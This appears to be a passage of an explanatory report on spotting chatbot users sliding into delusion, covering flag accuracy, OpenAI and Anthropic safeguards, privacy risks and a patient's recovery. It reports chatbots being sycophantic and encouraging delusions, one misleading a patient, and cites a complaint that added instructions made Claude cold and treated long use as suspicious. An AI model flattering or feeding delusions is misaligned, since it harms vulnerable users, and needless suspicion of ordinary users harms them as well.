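The 0.07% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can considerably change such estimates, and that a highly accurate test for a rare condition may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the true figure were 0.02%, fewer than 2% of the flags in the first row would be correct. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in one week.

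OpenAI's estimate includes people who were ill anyway, so people on the verge of a delusional spiral must be rarer than it suggests. An even smaller share of flags would therefore be correct if the warning came before the shift.

### What companies do in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations got longer. By that October, it was moving some sensitive conversations to safer models and showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

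What counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT to carry warning signs from one chat to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier messages, written by a separate model and kept for a limited time. OpenAI reports that these and related updates improved safe replies by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others, but doesn't give the starting rates. The summaries cover only these two dangers, so a user whose theory grows a little grander in each new chat would not trigger one unless self-harm or violence came up.

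OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose someone for the company to alert if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept the role beforehand. Trained staff review each case before an alert goes out, and the alert contains no chat text.

Claude has a similar classifier for suicide and self-harm, which displays a banner with sources of help. For delusions, Anthropic relies mainly on training. In simulated conversations with dozens of exchanges, its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when they continued older real conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic, they changed course appropriately only 10% to 37% of the time.

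Haiku 4.5 scored best of the three models on this harder test. Its training had emphasized pushback, which Anthropic found could feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5, which scored worst. A model that starts a conversation well may therefore still be poor at rescuing one that has already gone wrong.

All these figures describe what the chatbots wrote. None of the company documents reports whether a safeguard changed what users believed, how long they kept chatting or whether they became ill.

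### Flagging the person or changing the chatbot

Monitoring for delusions means analyzing some of the most private text people write. Akpinar and colleagues propose analyzing only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results, deleting them as soon as possible and avoiding routine human review. They also warn against using flags to judge individual users. But the replies can still reveal what users wrote, since more than a third of the chatbot messages in the donated logs restated what the user had said.

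Wrongly flagging a user can do harm too. A stored note that someone may be psychotic would be damaging if it leaked or appeared in a custody case, and the possibility of such a note could discourage the people who most need to talk. Users who feel watched might also switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

False flags are most likely for people whose ordinary language resembles a delusion. Someone may sincerely talk about past lives, prophecy or messages from ancestors because their religion teaches these things. A novelist may spend weeks writing as a prophet. In Akpinar's study, a language model working alone flagged 26.7% of replies from the companion chatbot Replika for claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of the flagged replies contained role-play stage directions, such as a hug between asterisks.

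Users can feel accused even by a change in the chatbot's tone. *The long conversation problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, objects that instructions Anthropic added to long Claude conversations made Claude cold and critical, had it scan users for mental health symptoms, and treated long use as suspicious in itself.

Changing the chatbot's behavior is usually safer than flagging the person. If only 6% of flagged users are affected, a company has to act on about 17 users to reach one who is. If the action is a more careful reply, the other 16 lose very little, but alerting 17 families would be hard to defend. Some changes don't require a flag at all. For example, a chatbot can avoid telling any user that it is conscious, so nobody has to guess who is vulnerable. Anthropic reports that with new training data, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for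 relationship advice, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. In simulated conversations, Shimgekar and colleagues lowered DelusionScore by giving the chatbot the score of the user's latest message, which requires scoring messages but not reporting them to anyone.

A better chatbot won't be enough for someone who is already ill. The 19-year-old's doctors switched him to long-acting injections so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take pills. They also agreed with him that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks and join an in-person support group. They didn't argue about whether Noah was right. Over about three months, his conviction weakened and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him. Because so many things changed at once, it isn't possible to tell which helped.

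Flagging a person is easier to justify when that person has asked for it. Someone who has recovered from one episode could choose in advance who should be told about another, much as Trusted Contact allows for self-harm. Flags would also be far more accurate in such a group. If 10% of its members were relapsing, 91% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with 6% among all users.
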